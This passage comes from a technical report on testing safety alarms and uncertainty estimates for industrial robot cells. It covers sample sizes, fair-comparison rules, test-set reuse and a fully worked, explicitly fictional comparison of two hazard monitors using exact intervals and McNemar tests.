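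This estimate depends on the 1% figure for gloves. If gloves are three times as common as that, so are the misses. The estimate is also sensitive to misses in conditions that the engineers sampled less often than they naturally occur. A single missed bare hand would raise it from 0.05% to 0.25%. Even with no misses in 500 bare-hand episodes, the engineers can rule out only bare-hand miss rates of 0.6% or more, so they can't claim an overall rate much below that. Weights also can't correct for a hazard that never appears in the test.

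Engineers can use simulations to search for a good $q$ automatically, but *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that the search needs many examples of failure. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) adds that $q$ often has to cover several separate kinds of failure. If the search finds only failures where the hand comes from the left, the estimate can be far too low and still look precise.

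Long episodes make the weights unstable. If engineers alter the probabilities at each of 50 steps, the weight of an episode is the product of 50 ratios. If every ratio is 0.9, the weight is about 0.005, and if every ratio is 1.1, it is about 117, so a few episodes can account for most of the result. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) write in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that existing methods don't scale to long sequences of decisions in large state spaces. Their method adjusts $q$ to the current situation at each step, and it gave more accurate estimates than the methods they compared it with on four systems.

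### Ranking, miss rate and whole cell

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One method ranks above another | Trials of both on the same mix of scenes | About 356 trials each to separate 60% from 70% |
| A miss rate is below a limit | Independent hazards of every kind that the claim includes, in realistic proportions | 299 without a miss for 1%, or 2,995 for 0.1% |
| A whole cell is safe enough | Limits on how often hazards occur and how often the detector misses them, tests of the fallback, and evidence for the hardware and other safeguards | For hands alone, at one failure per million hours, 1,000 hours of counting and about 530,000 staged hands without a miss |

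Ranking detectors doesn't show whether any of them meets a safety limit. A detector that misses 5% of hands is clearly better than one that misses 10%, but a plant should use neither as its only protection. Conversely, if two detectors each catch all 2,995 hands in a test, the plant still won't know which is better at catching hands. It may not need to know, since it can then choose the one with fewer false stops.

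A claim about a whole cell nearly always has to use evidence from before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how to combine the two for autonomous vehicles. Assessors state how confident they are, from simulation and checks of the design, that the system meets a strict goal. They then make the most pessimistic assumption that is consistent with this confidence. After $T$ failure-free hours, their confidence that the failure rate is no higher than $\lambda$ is at least

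$$\frac{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-\lambda T}}$$

where $\theta$ is the initial confidence and $\varepsilon$ is the strict goal. Suppose the goal for the cell is one failure in 100 million hours, and the assessors want to be 95% confident of no more than one in a million. If they start at 50%, they need 2.97 million failure-free hours, almost the same as before. If they start at 80%, they need 1.57 million. If they start at 95%, they need none, because they have assumed what they wanted to show.

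Most of the evidence for such a cell would therefore come from the arguments for the initial figure of 80% or 95%, so a reviewer should examine those arguments as closely as the trials. A light curtain with a documented failure rate supports a high initial figure much better than a simulator that leaves out the glove, provided the curtain covers every path a hand can take to the arm.

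## Rules for a fair comparison

A comparison is unfair if one supplier knew which gloves the engineers would use, even with 3,000 staged hands for each alarm. The test needs rules about what suppliers may know, what equipment they may use and which episodes count. A plant can have good reasons to relax a rule, but it should know what may then go wrong.

| Choice | Rule in the cell | Cheat or accident without it |
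|---|---|---|
| Data | All suppliers train on the same records and set thresholds on the same held-out records | One supplier wins because it had more pictures of black-coated housings |
| Tuning | Suppliers hand over a final version before they learn the test conditions | A supplier adds the test's gloves to its training data |
| False stops | The tester compares alarms at the same rate of false stops | An alarm that goes off constantly appears to be the most perceptive |
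| Computer | Every method runs on the plant's machine, with a time limit from picture to stop signal | A detector wins on a processor that the plant will never buy |
| Deferrals | Every deferral counts, and the arm carries out the fallback | A system skips the hard cases, or its stop traps a hand |

Equal data is hard to enforce because many detectors start from networks that someone else trained on huge picture collections. In *From Benchmarks to Reality*, Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) describe VAND 3.0, a competition for inspection methods. They concede that nobody can check whether those collections included one of the competition's public datasets. A researcher who wants to know which method is better still needs equal data. But a plant buying a finished product can let suppliers use whatever data they have, provided the test pictures come from its own line and no supplier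 has seen them.

Tuning on test data may do less harm than textbooks suggest. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five classification tasks, choosing settings such as the learning rate on either separate validation data or the test data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, tuning on the test data gave no advantage in 48% of runs, nearly always because both procedures picked the same settings. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test data, but a model tuned that way had an unfair lead over one tuned on validation data.

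However, their validation and test data came from the same pool. A plant's test deliberately includes new gloves and lamps, and in the engineering study described earlier, performance on the old data used for tuning was almost unrelated to performance under hard shift. A supplier who sees the new conditions therefore learns something it couldn't learn from its old data, so the rule is worth keeping.

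The rule should cover thresholds too. The original SuperAD inspection method set a threshold for each product using test pictures with known defects. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) instead held back an eighth of the defect-free training pictures and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their anomaly scores, multiplied by a constant. A plant can do this without any defective parts. But the researchers found by experiment that constants of 1.3 to 1.5 worked well, so test results may still have influenced the choice of constant.

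Alarms should be compared at the same false-stop rate. Suppose alarm A catches 96% of hands and stops the arm in 12% of harmless episodes, while alarm B catches 91% and stops it in 3%. If the tester lowers B's threshold until its false-stop rate is also 12%, B might catch 98%. Suppliers should therefore submit their alarm scores as well as their own stop decisions. The server for the MVTec AD 2 inspection benchmark collects both kinds of output. The scores let the tester match the false-stop rates, and the decisions show whether the supplier can choose a workable threshold. Matching can also show that methods differ little, as with the seven estimates that led to nearly identical decisions at the same answer rate.

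The first track of VAND 3.0 set no computing limit, and none of its entrants reported running time or memory use. The second track allowed one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card and five hours for the whole evaluation. For a robot alarm, the tester should also limit the time for each picture, because one slow calculation can cause an injury.

Testers can also accidentally exclude dangerous episodes. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes robot cells that test policies around the clock. If a motor fails, often because the arm has hit something hard, the system repeats the trial and reports only trials without motor failures. That is reasonable for measuring how well a policy opens drawers, but in a test of alarms it would remove many of the episodes in which the alarm should have stopped the arm.

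The order of trials matters when people take part. In *Benchmarking human-robot collaborative assembly tasks* (Duarte, Neves and Neto, 2024), 15 people assembled a model city by hand and with a robot's help. Those who had already built it with the robot were much faster by hand than those who had not. Similarly, a worker who spends a week with alarm A before trying alarm B will be more practised by the time they use B, so half of the workers should start with B.

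### Four simple baselines

A learned estimate also has to beat methods that need little or no learning.

| Baseline | In the cell | What the learned estimate must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | The worker checks every assembly, and the arm never moves | Save more than its misses cost, within the tolerated miss rate |
| Fixed safety margin | Every hole gets an interval of ±0.24 mm, and the arm keeps 1.00 m from people | Narrower intervals or shorter distances, with no more misses |
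| Conventional presence sensor | A light curtain stops the arm | Fewer stops, with no more missed hands |
| Plain confidence | A threshold on the network's softmax output | Enough extra errors caught at the same false-stop rate to justify the added computing time |

The second track of VAND 3.0 shows why such baselines are useful. WinCLIP, a published method, had an F1 score of 78.0%, only slightly above the 77.3% of a random model. As in the SAFECAST results, constant alarms can get a high F1. If 63% of the pictures show a defect, a detector that flags every picture scores 77%. The winning entry reached 93.6%, so it was possible to do much better than the random model.

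The presence sensor is often the hardest baseline to beat because it is simple and has a documented failure rate. Suppose a light curtain stops the arm 25 times in an eight-hour shift and a learned detector would stop it 15 times. At €0.50 a stop, the detector saves €5 a shift, or €2,500 in a 4,000-hour year. The plant may spend more than that on staging enough tests with hands to show that the detector is safe.

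Baselines need the same tuning effort as the new method. Fregonara and colleagues cite work by Brigato and others in which a plain baseline beat several specialised methods once the researchers tuned only three of its settings. If a supplier tunes its own estimate for a month but leaves the baseline's softmax threshold at 0.5, any difference in the results will mainly reflect the extra tuning.

### Who should run the test

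Someone who gains nothing from the result should run the trials. That could be an outside laboratory, or the plant's quality department if it didn't choose the supplier. Even an honest developer shouldn't run them, because its interest in the result could influence the many small decisions a test involves, such as whether to repeat an episode after a cable came loose.

The people who stage and judge the episodes shouldn't know which alarm is running. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses this precaution to compare robot policies across a network of seven universities. An evaluator arranges a scene, runs two unnamed policies one after the other and says which did better.

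Suppliers still need a chance to check the installation, since a wrong camera setting could ruin a good detector's score. They could run their software on a few practice episodes, confirm that the outputs are right and then leave.

### Public data, hidden labels and shared robots

| Arrangement | Protects against | Doesn't protect against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test data | Errors by the tester, because anyone can repeat the calculation | Tuning on the test | Very low |
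| Hidden labels on a server | Direct tuning on the labels | Repeated guessing, or labelling the pictures by hand | Someone has to run the server, and everyone depends on it |
| Physical robots run by others | Scenes chosen to suit one developer, and errors in a simulator | Rare hazards that nobody stages | Robots, staff and repairs |

MVTec, a machine-vision software company, owns the server for MVTec AD 2. Developers can download the private test pictures but not the labels, so a team could mark the defects itself. During VAND 3.0, each account could submit results twice a week, or about 12 times over the six-week competition. Teams could have several accounts, so a team with three could have submitted about 36 times. The organisers also required code and a report, and disqualified entries that they couldn't reproduce.

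Testing that depends on a host's server stops when the host takes it offline, as MVTec did in May 2026 while the judges evaluated the next competition. The dataset's licence also forbids commercial use, so a plant can read the rankings but can't simply use the images to choose its own inspection system.

RoboArena's evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks, so developers can't prepare for a fixed list. In the first study, they made 612 paired comparisons of seven policies. Atreya and colleagues also had the evaluators run the other five policies on every task, which gave 4,284 episodes and a reference ranking. The paired comparisons agreed with this ranking better than a conventional test of 44 episodes per policy did, and about 100 pairs were enough to match it well. But the pairs came from the same scenes as the reference ranking, which favours the paired comparisons. A ranking can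 also be broadly correct without settling the order of the top policies. Badithela and colleagues found that 5,106 RoboArena trials didn't separate the best five.

RoboArena has two further drawbacks for testing alarms. Developers run their policies on their own computers and send commands over the internet. Atreya and colleagues found the delay negligible for the static tasks they tested, but a delay of a few hundred milliseconds can prevent an arm from stopping in time. Evaluators also choose their own scenes, which makes it hard to change one condition at a time, such as the lamp.

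AutoEval automates the testing instead of spreading it among laboratories. A network judges whether the robot succeeded, and a separate policy resets the scene. One test cell ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours and needed human help three times. Its results had a correlation of 0.94 with those from human-run tests. Building a cell for a new task takes one to three hours of human work. Zhou and colleagues have opened two cells to outside users.

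In a detailed check of 50 trials, AutoEval counted three failures as successes. That 6% error rate is tolerable for ranking policies but far too high to support a claim that an alarm misses fewer than one hand in 1,000. Scores also fell after about eight hours because the motors overheated, so testers should alternate between the methods they are comparing. AutoEval doesn't support controlled changes in lighting or camera angle.

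Both projects score task performance, not uncertainty estimates. They could be adapted if each policy also sent an alarm score at every step, but someone would still have to stage the hazards.

### Test sets that wear out

Every reported score reveals a little about the hidden labels. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of an alarm, each with a true miss rate of 5%, to a test with 200 hands. On average, a version misses ten hands. If the versions' errors are independent, there is a 60% chance that the best one misses three or fewer, and the developer can then report a miss rate of 1.5% without having improved the alarm. Developers can also overfit indirectly. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that they borrow ideas from published work that presumably reports only the best of many attempts.

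In practice, reusing a test set has often done little damage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, after years of use. Scores fell on the new test sets, but newer models still did better than older ones. One reason may be that models trained on the same data make similar mistakes, so testing 100 versions gives far fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky score.

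*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines why reusing a test set causes less overfitting when there are many classes. A robot alarm may have less of this protection because it chooses between only two, stopping and continuing. A plant needs separate scores for hands, housings and customer complaints for other reasons, but these scores also reveal more about the test set.

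Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculated how many test cases $n$ a benchmark needs so that its best reported scores stay accurate after $k$ submissions. With $d$ criteria, which users may weight as they like, the worst case is

$$n = \begin{cases} \Theta(\log k) & \text{for a fixed } d \\ \Theta(\sqrt{k}) & \text{for } d \ge C \log k \end{cases}$$

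where $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to" and $C$ is a constant. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random submissions. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker finished first on the reused test data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials on average. The figure rose to 95% when the leaderboard showed the results on each task for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and the two leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem. The risk is small for a plant that tests three suppliers once, and larger for a public server that reports several kinds of error for years.

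The host can slow overfitting to the test set by limiting submissions. It can also use the Ladder, a rule by Blum and Hardt that changes the published score only after a clear improvement. Allouah and Duchi extend it to several criteria. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a reusable holdout, a method for checking many results against one dataset without overfitting to it. Such methods often add noise to the answers, which would make alarms for rare hazards harder to judge, because two or three misses can decide whether an alarm passes.

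The host eventually needs new cases, sometimes because the old ones have become too easy. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for their new set in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, noting that leading models on older benchmarks were often less than one percentage point apart.

The host could replace a third of the cases each year and publish the retired ones for practice. To keep results comparable, it should run a few unchanged reference methods on both the old and new sets. Suppose a reference alarm misses 4% of hands in the old set and 6% in the new one. A new alarm that misses 5% in the new set is then probably better than the reference, even though 5% is higher than the reference's old rate. Reference methods keep rankings comparable, but a tolerated miss rate is an absolute limit. If the new hands resemble the plant's work more closely, an alarm that passed on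 the old set has to pass again on the new one.

### Work that precedes a standard

Before a standards body can write a test method, people have to agree on what to measure. The COMPARE Ecosystem, a community with funding from the US National Science Foundation, is trying to reach that agreement for robot manipulation. *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem*, from the newsletter Six Degrees of Robotics, reports that COMPARE's members distinguish three levels of repeating a result in another laboratory: rebuilding the set-up, then getting the software to run, and finally obtaining the same numbers. It also reports that robotics has many safety standards but relatively few test methods for manipulation performance.

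Participants in one COMPARE meeting complained that touch sensors are hard to compare because their makers record different quantities in different formats. Alarms have the same problem, since one may output a probability and another a unitless score. A modest first step would be a common record of the time of the picture, the score, the stop signal and the result of the fallback.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed Assembly Task Boards, on which robots perform operations such as threading and meshing gears. Duarte and colleagues note that some of the boards' parts are hard to get, and designed their model city so that other laboratories can print most of it in about 26 hours. They measured assembly time and people's reported workload. NIST also advertises a global online competition for robot skills on its *Robotics* page. The robotics committee of ASTM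 International, a standards body, could turn agreed methods into formal standards.

The task boards, the model city and the COMPARE discussions concern how well robots handle objects, and none provides a test of uncertainty estimates. A NIST or ASTM working group may be preparing one, but a plant that needs a test now will have to write its own.

### Whether strict rules favour large laboratories

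Strict rules can exclude good ideas and small teams. Heckler-Kram and colleagues, writing about VAND 3.0, warn that organisers can't define every permitted solution in advance without harming creativity. A small team may also lack the robot, staff or computers that a demanding test requires.

Some rules help small teams. A limit of one graphics card removes much of the advantage of a large computing budget. RoboArena gives evaluators a credit for each comparison they run, and they can use it to have their own policy compared. Several institutions also donate comparisons to researchers without a robot. In 2026, the VAND workshop gave a separate prize for efficiency, so an entry could win without the highest accuracy.

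Stricter rules don't seem to have stopped progress in inspection methods. In VAND 3.0, teams could use a different network for each product. The 2026 rules required one design and one group of settings for all eight products, yet SuperADD scored 57.4% on the private test set with the usual lighting, compared with 53.8% for the previous year's winner. Part of the gain probably came from a newer pretrained network, which the rules still allowed.

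Rules that prescribe how an estimate must work are more likely to stop methods from developing. A test that accepts only probabilities would exclude alarm scores, and one that requires an ensemble would exclude any method that replaces ensembles. The rules need to prescribe only the inputs, the time limit and the choice between continuing and deferring. Large models that need more computing can enter a separate class, with their delay and cost listed next to the score.

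Testing with 2,995 staged hands is still expensive. A small team could share a mechanical dummy hand with other teams, or enter a ranking with fewer trials and make no claim about the miss rate. Lowering the required number of hands for small suppliers would help them, but the worker at the bench would bear the risk.

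## A complete test for one assembly cell

A plant that can't run a test with 2,995 staged hands can still run a useful smaller one, provided it claims no more than that test can support. Suppose the plant has to choose between two monitors for the assembly cell. A monitor is a program that watches the arm during an insertion and raises an alarm when something is going wrong. All the results for the cell are fictional, but a real plant would need the same calculations.

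### The specification

The engineers write the specification before either supplier delivers a monitor. *Guidelines for the development and use of safety testing procedures* (2022), from the European standards organisation CEN, likewise defines validation as a test against pass and fail criteria that are set in advance and account for the risk assessment.

| Item | Entry for the cell |
|---|---|
| Decision | Continue the insertion or stop |
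| Fallback | Stop and back off, which takes 8 seconds and costs €0.50 |
| Hazards, person within reach | 10 episodes with a dummy hand or head |
| Hazards, parts only | 20 jammed pins, 15 burred housings and 15 slipping pins |
| Tolerated false stops | 5% of ordinary episodes |
| Data | 1,200 ordinary episodes, 30 from each of 40 shifts, covering all batches and operators; 60 hazards from logs or staged, each in a different scene |
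| Score | Hazards in which the alarm comes early enough for the fallback to prevent harm |
| Sample size | 60 hazards, with no early stopping |
| Claim to be tested | On this mix of hazards, one monitor is in time more often than the other (exact paired test, 5% error) |

At 960 episodes a shift, a 5% false-stop rate causes 48 false stops, which cost €24. That is nearly twice the light curtain's 25 stops in the earlier example, so the monitor would be a poor replacement for the curtain. If the cell keeps the curtain and adds the monitor, the monitor has to save at least two €12 housings a shift to cover the cost of its false stops.

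Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 robot injuries in Korea. Hands and fingers accounted for 31% of them and the head or face for 24%, so the engineers use both a dummy hand and a dummy head. But 43% of the injuries happened during maintenance, when this monitor would be off, so the plant's claim can't extend to maintenance.

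COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021), a protocol from an EU-funded project, suggests harder cases, in which a dummy walks towards the robot with an arm stretched out, carries a thin stick, or reaches out with an arm that its body hides from the sensor. COVR expects a single sensor to fail the hidden-arm test unless the safety margin is very large. The engineers should include a hidden-arm case anyway, because a worker bending over the tray can hide a hand in the same way.

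Two severity classes are enough for 60 episodes. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* uses a much finer scale, in which level 1 is startling the worker, level 4 is bruises that need treatment, and levels 5 and 6 are deep cuts or crushing without lasting effects. A plant could record these levels, but some would contain only one or two episodes.

The engineers chose 60 hazards to detect a gap of 20 percentage points. If monitor 2 alone is in time for 25% of hazards and monitor 1 alone for 5%, the test has about an 80% chance of finding the difference. Measuring one monitor's own rate with a margin of ten points takes more data, about 100 real episodes according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

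Existing safety protocols use far fewer repetitions. COVR repeats each case ten times and passes the system only if all ten runs succeed, but ten successes rule out only failure rates of 26% or more. An example protocol in CEN's guidelines specifies at least three runs, and three successes rule out only rates of 63% or more. Such tests can detect faults that cause frequent failures, but they can't show that failures are rare.

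### Running the episodes

Both monitors process the same episodes on separate but identical computers. Neither can stop the arm, so the engineers can record when harm occurs without intervention. They use only the logged episodes in which the arm continued until the harm occurred. They then connect the stop signal and trigger the fallback 20 times at different points in the arm's movement.

The person who judges the episodes shouldn't be the one who wrote the criteria. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend this separation because it exposes vague wording. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two judged the episode a failure and one judged it a success.

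Even a precise criterion can be wrong. CEN's example protocol tests whether a mobile robot stops at a safe distance from a person. Under its instructions for analysing the data, the robot passes if the largest measured distance does not exceed the required minimum. A robot that stopped one centimetre from the person every time would pass. The protocol states the rule correctly elsewhere, but engineers should try every criterion on an obvious pass and an obvious failure before testing starts.

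The engineers also repeat a few reference scenes at the end. Kress-Gazit and colleagues did this after someone reorganised their laboratory. Their robot had previously folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts, but it failed in all eight new attempts. If they had not repeated the same scenes, they might have blamed the new result on chance.

### Results

The tester sets each monitor's threshold so that the monitor stops the arm in 60 of the 1,200 ordinary episodes. With these thresholds, the hazard episodes give the following results.

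| | Monitor 1 | Exact 95% interval | Monitor 2 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False stops | 60 of 1,200 (5%) | 3.8% to 6.4% | 60 of 1,200 (5%) | 3.8% to 6.4% |
| Any alarm | 57 of 60 (95%) | 86.1% to 99.0% | 51 of 60 (85%) | 73.4% to 92.9% |
| Alarm in time | 36 of 60 (60%) | 46.5% to 72.4% | 48 of 60 (80%) | 67.7% to 89.2% |

Monitor 1 raised 57 alarms, 21 of them too late, while monitor 2 raised 51, three of them too late. A test that counted every alarm would rank monitor 1 first, even though monitor 2 raised more alarms in time.

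An exact interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every rate that the result doesn't make too unlikely. For $k$ successes in $n$ episodes, the limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

If monitor 2's true in-time rate were 67.7%, for example, it would have a 2.5% chance of being in time in 48 or more episodes. The common approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would put the upper limit for monitor 1's alarm rate at 100.5%. *Physical AI* recommends exact or similar intervals for rates near 0 or 1 because the approximation is unreliable there.

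The in-time intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't settle the comparison, because they ignore the fact that both monitors watched the same episodes.

| | Monitor 2 in time | Monitor 2 not in time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 in time | 33 | 3 |
| Monitor 1 not in time | 15 | 9 |

Only the 18 episodes in which the monitors differ help to rank them. If the monitors were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3, in either direction, is

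$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{18}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{18} = \frac{2 \times 988}{262{,}144} \approx 0.0075$$

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* describes it as the usual choice when there are few disagreements, say under 20.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version because it is too cautious. In their 9,595 scenarios without a real difference, it gave a significant result only 2.0% of the time on average, although 5% was permitted. They prefer the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided *p*. Its rate averaged 3.5% and did not exceed 5% in any scenario. For the cell it gives 0.0044, so the conclusion is the same. In one of their medical examples, however, the exact version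 gave 0.070 and the mid-*p* version 0.039. The specification has to name the version, or the tester can choose the one that gives the preferred answer.

### Injuries and damaged parts

| Alarm in time | Monitor 1 | Exact 95% interval | Monitor 2 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person within reach | 8 of 10 | 44.4% to 97.5% | 7 of 10 | 34.8% to 93.3% |
| Parts only | 28 of 50 | 41.3% to 70.0% | 41 of 50 | 68.6% to 91.4% |

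Monitor 2's advantage comes entirely from the episodes that endanger only parts. Only monitor 2 was in time in 14 of these, and only monitor 1 in one (exact *p* about 0.001). In the ten episodes with a person, only monitor 1 was in time in two and only monitor 2 in one. An exact *p* below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements, even if they all favor the same monitor, so these three could not have shown which monitor was better, whatever their outcome. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots, similarly warns that its own ten episodes per task leave a margin of error of about 30 points when the success rate is near 50%.

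If the monitors disagreed in 30% of episodes and the true split of those disagreements were two to one, the engineers would need about 230 episodes with a person to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Combining the misses into one weighted total would hide this. If a missed person counts as 5,000 scrapped housings, monitor 1's misses total 10,022 and monitor 2's total 15,009, but a single episode accounts for monitor 1's entire lead. The plant should use severity to decide how much evidence to demand for each class, and a large weight can't replace that evidence.

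The plant may report that monitor 2 responds in time more often than monitor 1 on this mix of hazards, at a 5% false-stop rate. It must also report that it doesn't know which monitor is better at preventing injuries. The results don't support a claim that misses are rare for either monitor, and for the staged cases they contradict it. With a person within reach, the lower limit on the miss rate is 2.5% for monitor 1 and 6.7% for monitor 2, both far above the one in 1,000 that the plant tolerates for hands.

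Monitor 2 may still be worth buying to protect housings. If 2% of insertions jam, as in the first example, a shift has about 19 jams. At the rates for parts-only hazards, monitor 2 would save about 16 housings and monitor 1 about 11, a difference of roughly €60 a shift.

### A different mix of hazards

Suppose each monitor's in-time rate within a class stays the same, but the proportion of hazards that involve a person changes.

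| Hazards that involve a person | Monitor 1 in time | Monitor 2 in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 81% |
| 17% (the test) | 60% | 80% |
| 33% | 64% | 78% |
| 90% | 78% | 71% |

Monitor 1 leads instead when people are involved in more than about 72% of hazards. That could happen in a cell where parts rarely jam but workers often reach in. However, this reversal depends on a difference of one episode, eight against seven. If those counts were swapped, monitor 2 would lead for every mix. The plant can therefore say that its verdict may not hold where most hazards involve people, but not that monitor 1 would be better there.

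### Several episodes in one scene

The calculation also assumes 60 separate scenes. Suppose the engineers had saved time by building only 12 and running five episodes in each. Monitor 2's 15 wins could then come mostly from three scenes with the same shiny housing. For such data, Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, used a version of McNemar's test that Durkalski and others had developed. They were comparing the answers of 33 cancer patients with those of their relatives. Each pair answered many questions, so the answers weren't independent. The adjusted statistic is

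$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \left(d_k/n_k\right)^2}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of episodes in scene $k$, and $d_k$ is the number in which only monitor 2 was in time minus the number in which only monitor 1 was.

Suppose the differences are 5, 5, 4, 1, −1 and −2 in six scenes and zero in the others. The total is still 12, but the statistic is only 144/72, or 2.0, and *p* is about 0.16. With 60 separate scenes, the statistic would be 144/18, or 8.0, and *p* about 0.005. The formula is only approximate with so few scenes, so the engineers can check it by trying all 64 combinations of signs for the six differences. The total is at least 12 or at most −12 in 14 of them, so *p* is about 0.22. The plant could no longer claim that monitor 2 is better, even though the 60 results are the same.

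### A fallback that takes longer

The in-time counts depend on how fast the arm stops. If its brakes wear and it takes 450 ms to stop instead of 300, every alarm that was in time by less than 150 ms becomes too late. Suppose this affects 14 of monitor 2's alarms and 2 of monitor 1's. Each monitor is then in time in 34 of the 60 episodes, although neither program has changed.

Small variations in stopping time can also change a test's result. COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021) describes how to measure an arm's reaction and stopping time with a wire that unwinds as the arm moves. In its worked example, the sensor is placed at 1.85 m and must detect a person no closer than a distance calculated from the stopping time. A run that took 0.49 s to stop required 1.844 m and passed, while one that took 0.53 s required 1.898 m and failed. The engineers should therefore calculate the in-time counts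 with the longest stopping time they measured.

The protocol also triggers the stop at many points along the path, because nobody can tell beforehand which point is worst. Any later change to the robot program requires a new validation. For the cell, 20 triggered stops without a failure rule out only fallback failure rates of 14% or more, which is another reason to keep the light curtain.

### A one-page report

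Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend reporting counts and describing failures, even when a test can't rank two systems. In their sample report, they compared two learned policies on the same two-armed robot. The robot put an energy bar on a tray in 13 of 20 attempts with one policy and 14 of 20 with the other. With the first policy, the robot failed mostly because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early. With the second, it always picked up the bar but sometimes failed to put it on the tray. A buyer could use that information even though the success rates were nearly equal. The template below has a line for such descriptions.

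| Item | What to write | Entry for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The comparison or limit, and when the plant fixed it | Monitors 1 and 2 differ in alarms in time; fixed before delivery |
| System | Versions of the monitors and robot program, camera, computer | Version numbers and settings |
| Tester | Who ran and judged the episodes, and what they knew | Quality department, without knowing which monitor was which |
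| Decision and fallback | What an alarm changes | Continue, or stop and back off |
| Ordinary episodes | Number, origin, false stops | 1,200 from 40 shifts; 60 false stops for each monitor |
| Hazard episodes | Number, origin and scenes, by severity | 10 with a dummy person, 50 with parts only; 60 scenes |
| Exclusions | Excluded or repeated episodes, with reasons | None |
| Any alarm | Counts | 57 and 51 of 60 |
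| Alarm in time | Counts and exact 95% intervals | 36 of 60 (46.5% to 72.4%) and 48 of 60 (67.7% to 89.2%) |
| Paired result | Both, only 1, only 2, neither; test and *p* | 33, 3, 15, 9; exact McNemar, 0.0075 |
| By severity | Counts for each class | Person: 8 and 7 of 10. Parts: 28 and 41 of 50 |
| Fallback | Number of triggered stops, failures, slowest stop | 20 stops, no failures, 300 ms braking |
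| Failures | What the missed and late alarms had in common | 12 of monitor 1's 21 late alarms came with slipping pins |
| Supported | What the results allow the plant to say | Monitor 2 is better on this mix of hazards |
| Not supported | What readers might wrongly conclude | Any ranking for injuries, any claim of rare misses, any claim about maintenance |
| Test again after | Changes that make the result out of date | New monitor version, robot program, gloves, lamps or brakes |
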